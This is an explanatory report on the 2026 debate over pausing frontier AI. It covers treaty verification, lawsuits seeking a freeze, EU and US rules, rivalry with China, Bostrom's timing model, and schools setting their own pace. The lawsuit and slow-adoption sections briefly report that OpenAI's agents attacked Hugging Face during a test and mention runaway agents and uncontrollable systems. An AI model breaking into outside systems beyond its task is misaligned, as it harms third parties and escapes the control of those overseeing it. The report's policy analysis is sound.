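The penalties would have to deter states as well as companies. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions against countries that stay out. Yudkowsky wrote in his *Time* essay that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Within a country, criminal law could provide much of the deterrence. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

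Scher and colleagues would end the halt once developers could build superintelligence without catastrophic risk, which they think may take decades. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and its members could raise the compute limits in stages. But nobody can test a control method on a superintelligence without building one, so the council would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems.

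### Verification and secret projects

Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The arithmetic supports this for the largest runs. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would need about 116,000 H100s, which would draw well over 100 megawatts. A state would struggle to hide that from satellites and its own electricity engineers.

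A small violation would be much easier to hide. At 2025 prices, 400 H100 chips cost about $12.5 million. They draw around half a megawatt and could exceed the ban's limit in a month. With 2025 methods, the resulting model would be well behind the frontier, but the danger would grow if researchers found ways to train far more capable models with the same number of operations. The ban on large training runs therefore depends on the ban on research, which is harder to police because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

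Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and the chip's activity looks much the same as when the model is answering customers' questions. An inspector on site could check whether anyone then updates the model's weights, but might have to see commercial or military secrets to do so. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They also accept that the plan would give up the American lead in AI, forgo some benefits and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

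Existing attempts to track chips don't inspire much confidence. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* noted in November that Nvidia faced scrutiny over the alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips. A treaty could require every owner to register their chips, which export controls do not, but its enforcers would still have to find any chips already smuggled.

A halt in one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect that the two countries together could use benefits and pressure to bring in nearly every other state.

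The two powers are not close to such an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today. They want a draft ready in case leaders change their minds, and they warn that verification will become harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

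### Chips and methods that pile up

Even a pause that everyone obeyed could end in a sudden jump. Suppose governments stopped large training runs but left chip factories and research alone. If the stock of chips doubled each year, and better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, developers would have 64 times the effective computing power after three years. The first training run after the pause could skip several generations of models, leaving researchers no chance to study them. These growth rates are invented, but any steady growth leads to the same problem.

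The 2023 letter was open to this objection because its pause covered training runs and not chip production. Its supporters could answer that little would build up in six months. A pause of years needs a better answer, and the MIRI draft gives part of one by restricting research into training methods, as Lifland's wider pause would. Chips would still accumulate under the MIRI draft, which tracks new ones and controls their use. Chip makers would probably build fewer if nobody could train a larger model, although customers would still need chips to run existing ones.

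Governments could also limit the jump by raising the ceiling in steps when they end the pause. If the ceiling started at 10²⁴ and rose tenfold each year, a developer would have to wait three years for a run of 10²⁷, however many chips it owned. This works only while the monitoring system survives. If the treaty collapsed, every developer could use its whole stock of chips at once, and each would know that its rivals could too. The build-up of chips is therefore a strong objection to a short or narrow pause, but it is manageable under a broad pause that ends gradually and by agreement.

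### Asking a court to stop five companies

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They asked for an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than the companies' most capable current models, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Such an injunction would require neither a treaty nor an act of Congress.

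The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court stop a business practice that breaks other laws. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and interfering with other people's computer systems. They also have to show a loss of their own, and say they diverted money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna.

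Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The complaint cites a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint also alleges that the defendants "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

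The court can consider the actual harm from the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, but a judge could respond with a narrower order, such as one requiring proper isolation during tests. To win a freeze, the nonprofits will have to persuade the judge that a future catastrophe is likely enough to justify stopping five companies' main work. The judge would also need some way to tell whether a new model is "more capable". And an injunction would leave every other developer free to continue, including those in China.

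Several states have made related requests in court. Florida's motion against OpenAI was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In response to Florida, OpenAI's spokesman said that safety policies should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking the court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

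### What public authorities can already do

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company barred from selling a model in the EU could still sell it elsewhere and train its successor.

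American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to disclose information. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York's legislators first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Under either law, a developer could report serious risks in a model and still release it.

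The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The White House says it completed a voluntary framework in August for reviewing advanced models before release. Outsiders can't yet tell whether officials could use the framework to hold a model back, and Protect Democracy has sued for details, including the legal authority for it (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

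Talks between the United States and China are at an earlier stage. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met again in November, the US treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit which AI systems either country trains.

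| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, its sale in the EU, but not its training |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, it requires reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, it requires reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| US-China dialogue | Talks under way | No |
| Lawsuits in US courts | Pending | Yes, if a judge grants an injunction |
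| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, including its development and internal use |

Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act would bring federal law closest to a power to pause. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. An official would have to make that finding about a particular developer's activity, whereas supporters of a general halt would make developers prove that a system is safe before they build it.

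### Public opinion and the new Congress

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with its superintelligence statement. In that poll, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported unregulated development as it then stood. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5 per cent figure can't support that conclusion, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want AI to advance quickly under some rules.

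The elections of November 2026 are harder to interpret. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, but people may oppose these centres because of their electricity bills. There is good evidence that most Americans want AI to slow down or face stricter rules. Support for halting all frontier development is less certain, because supporting a halt is a much bigger commitment than agreeing that progress is too fast.

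The Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. The outgoing Republican Congress declined to restrict AI, but the Democrats are preparing many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development without waiting for the new year. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, with a budget of at least $1 million, to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

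None of this has yet given the federal government new power to delay a model. The Associated Press reported that by 4 December lawmakers had not agreed on which proposals to put into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that any bill would also need to get past a president who prefers light regulation. If Trump vetoed a mandatory pause, overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, including those of many Republicans.

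## The case against slowing down

Trump, whose veto could block a mandatory pause, opposes any slowdown mainly because of China. Other opponents worry more about patients who would die waiting for new treatments, or about giving officials the power to forbid AI research. Some think a slowdown is unnecessary because AI spreads through society slowly anyway.

### Rivalry with China

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, reporters asked Trump whether AI needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI but said "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating its risks, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump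 will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that he called the warnings "a hoax" the next day in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who also thinks the risks are overblown.

The argument that the United States must race China has three premises: that the country with the best AI will dominate the others, that China will keep going if the United States slows down, and that losing the race is more dangerous than taking part in it. Amodei largely accepts the first two, and wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He disagrees with the third, because a country could win the race and then lose control of its AI.

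Beijing also objected, for nearly the opposite reason. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times used the phrase "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Global Times also complained of "regulatory monopolies" that would hold China back, in a passage quoted by Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*.

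Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for this. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Trump fears a slowdown would let China catch up, while Global Times fears it would keep China behind. If both countries slowed equally, the American lead would stay the same. China would be giving up its chance of overtaking in return for greater safety, so it may want something more before it agrees.

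### What a delay would do to the American lead

Estimates of the American lead over China range from about three months to a year. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The same article cites estimates of about seven months and says the gap might be widening. In November Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

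The gap looked smaller in July, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and published results on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. A developer can choose tests that suit its own model, so an outside evaluation such as CAISI's is better evidence. But CAISI compared only models that the public could use, which can miss part of the American lead in development. For example, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later said that this probably lost the company a good part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches.

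The table shows how a delay that affected every American developer equally would change a lead of 6 or 12 months. The middle columns show the result if China carries on as before, and the last two show the result if each month of American delay also slows China by half a month. The half-month figure is invented.

| American delay | 6-month lead, China unaffected | 12-month lead, China unaffected | 6-month lead, China partly slowed | 12-month lead, China partly slowed |
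|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.6 months ahead | 10.6 months ahead | 5.3 months ahead | 11.3 months ahead |
| Six months | Level | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| Two years | 18 months behind | 12 months behind | 6 months behind | Level |

A year at half speed has the same effect as a six-month delay. A six-week delay would make little difference, and Anthropic's postponement set the United States back by less than that because its American rivals kept going. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But in September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could provide the extra year or two he wants without sacrificing the American lead. By his own estimate of the lead, that would work only if China also slows down or the lead grows first.

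If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down somewhat too, without meaning to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The effect would fade as Chinese companies caught up, because they would have less to copy.

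A compulsory waiting period could use up more of the American lead than it first appears. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that recursive self-improvement would run through six more generations of Claude before reaching much higher capability. He thinks a 14-day wait is far too short for this. Six such waits would take at most 84 days, but six waits of 60 to 90 days could take 12 to 18 months. The law that Amodei proposes could therefore use up the whole lead in the situation he designed it for, unless China adopted a similar rule.

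### Export controls as a reply

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the argument about China jumping ahead was "absolutely correct". He wants to use export controls to lengthen the American lead, then use part of that lead to work on safety. With a two-year lead, he said, American companies might be able to spend six months making their systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. If the lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates, the same delay would leave them two months ahead.

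This plan depends on whether a lack of chips is holding China back. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and that America has more of it. The article says better algorithms matter less to the race because each country soon copies or steals the other's. Anthropic likewise says that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too little computing power, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls.

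If that is right, closing the loopholes would lengthen the lead only gradually, while a slowdown that began now would use up today's lead. Tighter controls would also give Beijing another reason to see the plan as containment, which would make Amodei's third step, an understanding with China, harder to reach. Export controls are a reasonable answer for a delay of a few months, but a delay of a year or two would need either an agreement with China or a much longer lead than any of these estimates suggests.

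### The cost of waiting for cures

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can do this, delaying it means more people will die, and opponents of a slowdown want its supporters to count those deaths.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people now alive, lowering the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A year of safety work would have to remove about a fourteenth of the risk if the chance is 10 per cent to begin with, and nearly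 three-quarters of it if the chance is 1 per cent.

No technology would prevent every death at once. The next table shows how the result depends on this and other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death | 0.73 |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| AI prevents every death but gives each person only 10 more years, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.18 |
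| AI prevents every death, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 |

A gradual start lowers the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose AI prevented 10 per cent of deaths in its first year, 20 per cent in its second, and so on up to 50 per cent in its fifth year and after. A year's delay would reduce the share of deaths prevented by 10 percentage points in each of five years. That adds up to about 30 million lives, the same as if AI had prevented half of all deaths from the start. The threshold depends mostly on how many deaths AI would eventually prevent, which nobody knows. Counting the illness and poverty that AI could relieve would raise the threshold, since a delay would prolong them too.

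The calculation also assumes that slower development at the frontier delays medicine by the same amount, which might not be true. Under the compute limit that Scher and colleagues propose, researchers could keep using existing models to look for drugs. Fewer people would die because of a slowdown if much of the medical benefit comes from these models.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed the racing model with two others, has worked out a much fuller version. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them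 an average of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then gives more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the average person gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting is a third option, because safety research can lower the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. If the risk starts at p and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait is:

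t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a result below zero means launching at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | Removes 10% a year | Removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
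| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When safety progress is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extremely high, and when it is very fast, the need to wait soon ends. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. Under the formula, people wait until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19 per cent. People would then launch a system with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because waiting longer would lower their chance of living to see it succeed.

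The result depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, more than three times the actual share of about 0.7 per cent. Most people alive today are far from old age, so they lose less by waiting a year than the model implies. At the actual rate, the risk would have to fall to about 6 per cent before launch. Starting from 20 per cent, the wait would be between 11 and 12 years instead of 8 months, or somewhat shorter if the model accounted for today's population growing older. Bostrom's general approach still holds after this correction, but his case for haste is much weaker.

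He then separates the time before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, from the time between having it and fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. So he would move quickly towards AGI and then pause, often for some months or a few years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei would slow down earlier, because he thinks researchers can already learn a lot from current models.

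Discounting the future or being averse to risk usually lengthens the best wait before launch, and giving priority to the sick and the poor shortens it. Bostrom also accepts that a breakthrough against ageing without AGI could justify waiting as long as 50 years, since most people could then expect to live to see the launch. By his reasoning, old people should generally want an earlier launch than young people, but not all of them do. In *Full speed ahead*, which he wrote at 58, Häggström calls speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

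Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out people not yet born, which is its most important omission. In the forum version, he warned that his analysis omitted factors that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would have to consider. He had shown in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. The 2026 paper is a strong argument against a permanent ban for people who care mainly about those now alive, but it gives much less support to those who oppose any slowdown.

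### Power over who may build AI

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, criticized Amodei's November essay on different grounds. He argued that the weak point of its plan is the regulator, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to use their many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker reported that he called the plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

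The first part of this objection is stronger. If the regulator can block models, a government could abuse that power to punish a company that criticised it or to help a favoured rival. Legislators could reduce the danger by making the regulator publish its reasons, setting a deadline for each decision and letting companies appeal to a court. But a company that wins its appeal after a year may already have lost its place in the market.

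The worry about newcomers applies less clearly to this plan. Anthropic's June framework would exempt smaller companies, so the burden would fall first on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Slowing frontier development would also help smaller companies catch up, though they could face a barrier later if the rules required methods that only the first companies knew how to use. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also suspects that established companies want rules that hold back newer rivals. He would let a developer slow down whenever it was worried about its own models, and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

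Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, several of which involve power. Governments might exempt national security, which would push AI work into the military. They might also build a strong enforcement apparatus that could move society toward totalitarianism. A temporary halt might become permanent without a formal decision. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to work on safety, because this needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. He thinks a government moratorium carries more of these dangers, and that a tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because nobody anywhere could continue.

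The objection therefore has almost no force against Anthropic's 14-day rule and a lot against a treaty that would police research and private collections of chips. A law like Amodei's falls in between, and the objection's force there depends mostly on the details of the agency's powers. But doing nothing would also concentrate power. If a few companies race ahead, their executives could control systems that no official or competitor can match. A company can use a model it builds, which an official can't do just by having the power to forbid it. People who worry about concentrated power therefore have reason to limit the companies as well as the regulator.

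### Slow adoption and resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI's effects will come fast enough to need a slowdown. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need time to turn them into useful products, and people and institutions take longer still to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to notice and correct problems.

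They therefore prefer resilience (the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it) to restrictions on who can build AI. A model can't easily detect whether the person asking it for a persuasive email is a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank's checks can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. They also argue that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so a failure at any one of them would do more damage.

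Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related argument in April 2023, in an online discussion about the six-month pause with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. He was willing to regulate products that reach the public, but not research and development, because he thought stopping research would also stop people from learning how to make AI safer. He has long argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the wide release of models in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that when many institutions have good AI, the larger ones can hold back bad actors with fewer resources. But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly as AI approached superintelligence.

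Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will transform every workplace within a year or two. It is much weaker evidence against dangers that don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the attack did not depend on Hugging Face adopting anything. Developers can also use a new model in their own research within days, without the long reorganisation that a hospital or factory needs. LeCun's distinction between research and products has the same weakness, since a model can do harm before it becomes a product.

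Resilience works best against harm that a society can survive and learn from. Banks can improve their checks after a wave of fraud, but the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict would leave no one to recover. Resilience to lesser dangers also takes time to build. A hospital may need years to replace computers that no longer receive security updates, and slowing frontier AI would give it more time before attackers had much stronger tools. Resilience and a slowdown can therefore support each other, although Narayanan and Kapoor present resilience as an alternative to restrictions.

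Some researchers want governments to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, which slow adoption would not hold back. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America. It also wants the US government to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. These steps would not reduce the United States' lead now, and would make a joint slowdown easier to arrange if both governments later wanted one.

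## The case for schools and other users setting their own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. Some educators go further and argue that institutions should adopt it slowly and set the pace themselves. A school is responsible for the children in its care and knows what it is trying to teach them, while a company that sells AI has neither that duty nor that knowledge. The school should therefore decide from its own evidence when a tool is ready for its students, regardless of when the company releases it. Hospitals and employers could make the same argument about patients and staff.

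Schools and other users can set their own pace without settling the argument about extinction risk. Justin Reich, who runs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, said technology executives "are not honest" and are "really bad at predicting the future", as Klein (2026) reported in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse*. He wants schools to deal with present harms, such as deepfakes and students who let a chatbot do their thinking. His criticism also weakens the case for hurrying, since executives who predict badly can't tell schools what skills today's seven-year-olds will need at work. Reich has received funding from Google, Microsoft and Apple, according to the author's note to *History warns us to beware of AI hype for schools*.

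### Who answers for students

Parents can hold a school to account in ways they can't with a software company. A company has to obey privacy law and honour its contracts, but its staff don't have to explain to parents why a child can't write a paragraph unaided. When New York City published draft guidance on AI in 2026, the city received about 6,500 comments, which helped persuade officials to restrict student use for a year.

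Pressure from parents doesn't guarantee that a school follows the evidence, though. According to Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like*, no major study of AI and learning appeared between the city's guidance in March and its restrictions in September. Parents had simply become angrier with technology companies. A city that tightens its rules because public opinion changed could loosen them for the same reason.

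An institution can also act for people without asking them. California State University signed a $16.9 million agreement with OpenAI in 2025. Common Dreams' *The University’s Soul Has Been Uploaded* reports that a statewide student leader said nobody had consulted her association, while officials pointed to an advisory committee with student and faculty members.

People who want users to set the pace disagree about which users should decide. One proposal, in a December 2026 Observer essay on who controls learning, is to give teachers the final say. Education Week (2026) reported that Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, prefers rules for a school or community to one rule for a whole district, especially a big one. Michael Horn, who lectures at Harvard's education school, made a similar case to Hess (2026) in *Schools Are Urged to Embrace AI—and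 Ban Phones*. He said that families who choose schools built around AI want to make their choices "on the ground, not from on high as blanket bans".

It would make sense for a school district to rule out unsafe tools, since it can bargain with companies and pay someone to check whether an app shares students' data, which a teacher can't easily find out. Teachers could then choose whether to use the rest, because they know their classes much better than the district does.

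### What schools know and what sellers know

Schools can reasonably claim to know their own purpose. Companies generally design consumer AI to make interactions faster, easier and more frequent, as the Observer essay notes. But a student learning to write needs to attempt a paragraph, get it wrong and fix it. A chatbot that supplies a finished paragraph takes that practice away, however good the paragraph is.

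But a school that knows the purpose may still not know which tools serve it. By 2024 the average American school district used nearly 2,700 educational technology tools a year, according to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) by Jennifer Weber, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. She cites research in which most school leaders could not identify the basic tools in use in their own schools. Only one in five classroom products has any evidence that it can improve teaching or learning, according to Brookings' *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*.

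Careful teachers have been wrong too. In *What past education technology failures can teach us about the future*, Reich recalls starting in 2003 to teach students to judge websites with a checklist that covered such things as currency and authority. Teachers taught this method to millions of students for nearly two decades, but it didn't work. The first peer-reviewed study of an effective method, Reich writes, appeared only in 2019. It found that novices who used the checklist techniques did very poorly at telling truth from fiction, while experts quickly left a page to see what other sources said about it.

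Some sellers understand teaching or can hire people who do. OpenAI worked with Estonian education experts to develop a version of ChatGPT for the country's secondary schools. A developer also knows how it trained a model and where the model failed in tests, which a school can't find out by itself. But sellers don't know a particular class, and they get paid whether or not its students learn. Before signing a contract, a district needs them to answer questions like those in the Observer essay: what data the tool collects, whether teachers can understand its recommendations, and whether the district could leave without losing basic tools.

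Reich suggests that schools collect their own evidence while they wait for researchers. A science teacher who lets students use AI for feedback on lab reports could compare the new reports with reports from about 2022. This is quick and easy, but it will reliably detect only large effects. As a rule of thumb, a comparison needs about 16/d² reports in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. With 30 reports in each group, d is about 0.7, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the top quarter. To detect a more typical effect of 0.2, the teacher would need about 400 in each group. The students should also write the new reports without AI, because otherwise the grades will partly reflect the chatbot's work.

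Schools can't wait for definitive research on each model. A trial lasting a school year, plus six months of analysis, would take about 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks apart, and at that rate it would release seven more models before the results came out. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing a teaching method, such as having students write first and then compare their work with a chatbot's. The findings might still hold for the next model, although a much more capable one would need a new trial.

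### Winthrop's three reasons for going slowly

Rebecca Winthrop directs the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution. Her motto in Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026) comes from a district leader who told her his approach to AI was to "slow down to go fast". Before bringing in new tools, he and his team measured screen time across the district and reviewed how teachers taught.

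Winthrop's first reason is that the risks are real, especially when children heavily use general-purpose chatbots. These chatbots can manipulate children emotionally or let them skip the effort that learning requires. Even Estonia's specially designed tool had mixed results in its first year. Teachers saved an average of 1.8 hours a week on administration, but 73.4 per cent agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Many students said they now turned to AI before asking a teacher. These survey answers reflect what teachers and students noticed and don't measure how much anyone learned.

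She also argues that schools can slow down without stopping every use. They can keep translation for students learning the language, assistive technology for students with learning differences, and tools that help teachers. She thinks schools need to win back parents, who have lost trust in technology companies. When Utah audited its schools' educational technology, half the tools violated student privacy agreements.

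Parents' distrust provides the best support for the "go fast" half of the motto. District leaders who moved quickly on AI without community support are now pulling back, according to Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm*. A district that has to withdraw a tool after buying it and training teachers to use it loses time and money. But a district that starts late will gain trust and evidence only if it uses the delay to consult families and test tools.

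Her first reason rests partly on a year-long study of how AI in education might go wrong, which she called a "premortem" in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology. Brookings' *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026) reports the study's finding that, on the current path, the potential risks to students overshadow the benefits. William Penuel, who reviewed the full report for NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objected that it did not systematically weigh evidence by quality. A premortem can identify possible failures without showing how likely each one is, so the study is a better reason to watch for these harms than to conclude that they outweigh the benefits.

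### Waiting and refusing

Winthrop and Reich want schools to wait until they know more. Other critics ask why AI should be in the classroom at all. The Common Dreams essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to bring it in, and asks universities to compare the cost of AI with the cost of smaller classes, tutoring and libraries. It also calls for a right to refuse AI and an equivalent way for students to complete a course without it.

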